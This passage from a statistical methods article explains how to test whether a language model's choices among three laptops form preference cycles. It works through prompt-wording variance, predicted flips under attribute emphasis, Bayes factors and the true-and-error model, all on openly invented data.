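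### Why more samples can't replace more wordings

Asking the same question 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but almost no information about how it would respond to a different wording. The usual correction, set out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt.

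The correction can be large even when the correlation is modest. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) analysed 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, with a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt. The responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the original confidence intervals should have been 2.3 times as wide.

For the laptops, the simplest approach is to calculate the log-odds sum for each wording and treat the eight sums as the data. Their average is 2.07 and their standard deviation is 0.77, so the standard error is 0.77/√8, or 0.27. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.13. With eight wordings, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the average, from 1.43 to 2.71.

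Doubling the number of wordings would lower the standard error from 0.27 to 0.19, whereas collecting ten times as many answers per wording would lower it only to 0.24. An analyst can estimate these figures from a small pilot. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes this as standard practice in trials that randomise groups, and warns that common methods for correlated data understate the error when there are few groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases, but three is too few here because the 95% interval would extend 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate.

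One answer per wording is not enough either, because chance variation between samples then looks like an effect of the prompt (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026). Differences due to the choice of model and temperature don't average out, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), so an analyst should report each setting separately.

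### Testing the pattern of flips

The fourth step is to compare the choices made under the emphasised prompts with the predictions. Under voting, each emphasis should reverse one preference, marked as a flip in the table below, and leave the direction of the other two unchanged.

The sizes of the predictions come from the manipulation check on 156 other pairs of laptops. In the invented data, emphasising battery gives voting coefficients of 1.20 for battery, 0.44 for price and 0.46 for speed. Battery therefore has 57% of the weight, which is enough for a flip. Price has 55% of the weight when it is emphasised, and speed has 57%. The table compares the predicted log-odds with the observed log-odds, which are averaged over the eight wordings and have standard errors of about 0.11.

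| Emphasis | Choice | Observed | Voting | Single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | A over B | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| Battery | B over C | 1.24 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Battery | C over A (flip) | −0.36 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Price | A over B (flip) | −0.31 | −0.22 | −0.91 |
| Price | B over C | 1.17 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| Price | C over A | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Speed | A over B | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
| Speed | B over C (flip) | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.98 |
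| Speed | C over A | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.46 |

All nine choices are in the predicted direction. The flip under speed is uncertain because −0.12 is only about one standard error below zero, but the preference for B over C has clearly weakened from its original 0.74.

The directions alone don't favour voting over a single scale, because both predict the same ones. They count as flips only if the cycle existed before any attribute was emphasised. If a model has a single scale on which the three laptops tie, its majority choices will form the forward cycle by chance one time in eight. Emphasising battery, price and speed in turn will then produce each attribute's own ranking. Each ranking will differ from the chance cycle in exactly the predicted pair, so the result will look like a perfect match. A baseline sum of 2.07 with a standard error of 0.27 rules this out.

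The sizes of the log-odds are more informative. Voting's predictions are off by 0.08 on average, and the single scale's by 0.69. The single scale's error is large because its three log-odds must add up to zero under each emphasis, while the observed sums are 2.03, 1.97 and 2.18.

### Comparing models by the patterns they allow

Order-constrained model comparison expresses each account as a set of inequalities on the choice probabilities, such as "all three are above one half" for the forward cycle, so the analyst doesn't have to specify exact values. Heck and Davis-Stober (2018), in *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints*, explain how to measure the support for such a set with a Bayes factor. The analyst draws many random sets of choice probabilities from the prior distribution and from the posterior, and finds the share of each that satisfies the inequalities. The Bayes factor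 is the posterior share divided by the prior share, and it compares the account with a model that allows any probabilities. The R package multinomineq does the calculation.

With three laptops, if all choice probabilities are equally likely at first, the forward cycle starts with a probability of one eighth. If the model then makes each forward choice 62 times out of 100, that probability rises to about 97%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the final probability to the starting one, or 7.8. The probability of weak stochastic transitivity falls from three quarters to under 3%, so its Bayes factor is about 230 times smaller.

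A test of transitivity alone is weak with so few options. Weak stochastic transitivity already covers three quarters of the possibilities, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 1.33, however orderly the choices are. Song and colleagues required 3.16 for substantial evidence. They could reach that threshold because they used five gambles. With five options, only about 12% of the possibilities are transitive, so the Bayes factor can reach 8.5.

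The method assumes that all answers for a pair come from one fixed probability, or at least that their order carries no information. This assumption is reasonable for fresh conversations with one wording, but not for answers pooled across wordings. The method also compares patterns of preference rather than the mechanisms behind them, so a high Bayes factor for the forward cycle supports both turn-taking and voting, since both produce that cycle.

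### The true-and-error model

The true-and-error model, which Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied to the 1969 gambles, estimates error rates from answers that change when a question is repeated. It assumes that true preferences stay the same within a short session, as Birnbaum (2021) states in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*.

With three pairs asked twice each, there are 64 possible sets of answers. The model predicts how often each set occurs, using a separate error rate for each pair and a probability for each of the eight patterns of true preference. The analyst fits it once with all eight patterns and again without the two cycles. If the second fit is significantly worse, some true preferences were cyclical. Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice 60 times over 30 sessions and found significant evidence of cyclical preferences in seven people.

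The model allows preferences to change between sessions, which makes the two answers within a session correlated. Someone who prefers A in half of the sessions, with a 10% error rate, will choose A twice in 41% of sessions, compared with 25% if the two answers were independent.

This trace disappears when a language model answers each question in a fresh conversation, because two answers to the same prompt are then independent, whatever produced them. Suppose a turn-taking model draws a new criterion for every answer and makes each forward choice two thirds of the time. Its repeated answers disagree in four cases out of nine, which implies an error rate of one third under the true-and-error model. That model would fit the answers perfectly, and the fit would lead us to conclude that the language model always has a cyclical preference, even though every answer followed a consistent ranking.

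The true-and-error model needs something that stays fixed across the two answers to each pair. Asking all six questions in one conversation would provide it, but the language model could then copy its earlier answers, which would make the error rate look too low. It is better to treat each wording as a separate person. With a hundred or more wordings and two answers per pair for each, the true-and-error model can estimate the share of wordings that produce a cycle, but it can't distinguish voting from turn-taking.

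### Looking for cycles among many options

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) presents a test for larger sets of options. The test fits the best single scale to all the comparisons, then adds up the squared gaps between the scale and the data. For three laptops with equally precise comparisons, it adds nothing to the log-odds sum, because each gap is one third of that sum. With dozens of laptops, it combines evidence from every triple.

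Their simulations also show that naming the right cycles in advance makes weak cycles easier to detect. With 30 options and ten comparisons per pair, a test of the correct three triples detected weak cycles 71% of the time, against 37% for the general test. But with stronger cycles, a test of the wrong triples detected them only 35% of the time, while the general test almost always did.

The test assumes graded outcomes, such as the winning margin in a basketball game, with independent errors of equal spread. Singh and Davidov describe a version for two-way choices but do not consider it fully satisfactory. Using token probabilities avoids the need for that version, because the log-odds under each wording are a graded outcome.

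A significant result doesn't always mean that the choices form a cycle, because a ranking can outweigh the circular part. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work out when this happens. If the ranking adds r to each neighbouring preference and the circular part adds c, the log-odds of A over C are 2r − c, so the choices form a cycle only if r is less than half of c. In the invented baseline c is 0.69, so emphasising battery breaks the cycle only if it adds a ranking with r above about 0.35.

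### A verdict on the invented data

The baseline cycle is real and persists under sham emphasis, with a log-odds sum of 2.09. Each emphasis shifts the preference in the pair it was predicted to affect, while the sum stays near 2. Under every emphasis, the preference between the top and bottom laptops is the weakest of the three, whereas a single scale would make it the strongest. Noise therefore doesn't explain the results, unless the error rate in each pair happens to change with each emphasis in exactly the way needed to produce this pattern.

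Turn-taking is harder to exclude. Averaged over the eight wordings, the three baseline probabilities add up to 1.99, very close to the 2 that turn-taking predicts. But looking at each wording separately shows that they add up to 2.27 under wording 6, more than three standard errors above the limit of 2. Such a large excess is too unlikely to be chance, even among eight wordings, so turn-taking alone cannot explain the answers to wording 6.

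The last alternative to voting is the shifting-weights account with g at 0.5, and only the prompt with doubled battery differences can distinguish the two. The shifting-weights account predicts that the model will choose C over A half the time under that prompt. In the invented data, the model still chooses C with probability 0.63, close to the baseline of 0.64. The choices therefore fit a noisy weighted vote on battery, price and speed.

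### Reading other results

Real data will often be less tidy. The table lists the likely outcomes and how to read them.

| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| Forward cycle at baseline, one matching flip per emphasis, log-odds sum still positive | Several criteria. A total above 2 favours voting over turn-taking, and doubling the differences tests for shifting weights. |
| Forward and reverse cycles equally common, log-odds sum close to zero | A single noisy scale with near-ties, provided the interval is narrow and no wordings with opposite cycles cancel out. |
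| Reverse cycle at baseline | Evidence against voting on these attributes. Salience theory or a threshold rule may explain it. |
| Flips under sham emphasis as well | The formatting affects choices in general, so the other flips are not evidence about criteria. |
| No change, and the emphasised attribute has less than half of the weight | A failed manipulation, which supports no account. |
| No change, although the emphasised attribute has more than half of the weight | Evidence against voting and turn-taking. |
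| Matching flips, but the log-odds sum falls to zero | The emphasis may have led the model to score each laptop as a whole. |

A reverse cycle is evidence against the theory that predicted the direction, even though it is still a cycle. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives an example. Butler and Pogrebna had designed sets of three gambles so that people who chose whichever gamble was more likely to pay more would cycle in a known direction. In the set with the most cycles, 26 of 100 people gave the opposite cycle both times they answered, and nobody gave the predicted one twice. Under the true-and-error model, an estimated 51% of people had the opposite preference for that set, and 18% did on average over all 11 sets. The data were good evidence that some people have cyclical preferences, but they also counted strongly against the theory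 behind the design.

### The objection that some attribute will always fit

An explanation made up after seeing the cycle proves little, because laptops have many attributes and an analyst can often find three that happen to fit. Suppose an analyst has ten candidate attributes, each of which ranks three laptops at random. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and each has a 1 in 36 chance of producing the observed cycle by majority vote. On average, more than three of these explanations will fit by coincidence.

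An analyst should write down the attributes, the direction of the cycle, the expected flips and the rules for excluding answers before collecting the data. Exclusions matter because refusals may be more common for some pairs than others. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* discards answers that name neither option. This rule is clear, but the analyst should also report how many answers it removes from each pair.

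New sets of laptops provide a further safeguard that different wordings of one question can't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) even counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. By that standard, the invented baseline is one observation about how the model chooses between products.

Voting makes predictions for any new trio, including trios without a cycle. Each attribute adds its coefficient to the log-odds sum if it ranks the laptops A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B, and subtracts it otherwise. Suppose the coefficients under the ordinary prompt are 0.72 for battery, 0.70 for price and 0.66 for speed. The sum for the original trio is then 0.72 + 0.70 + 0.66 = 2.08. If A and C exchange speed ratings, speed ranks the laptops A, C, B, and the sum should fall to 0.72 + 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.76. The majority choices should then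 follow the ranking A, B, C. A single scale predicts a sum of zero for both trios. An analyst who picked the three attributes only because they matched the first cycle would have no reason to expect 0.76 for the second trio.
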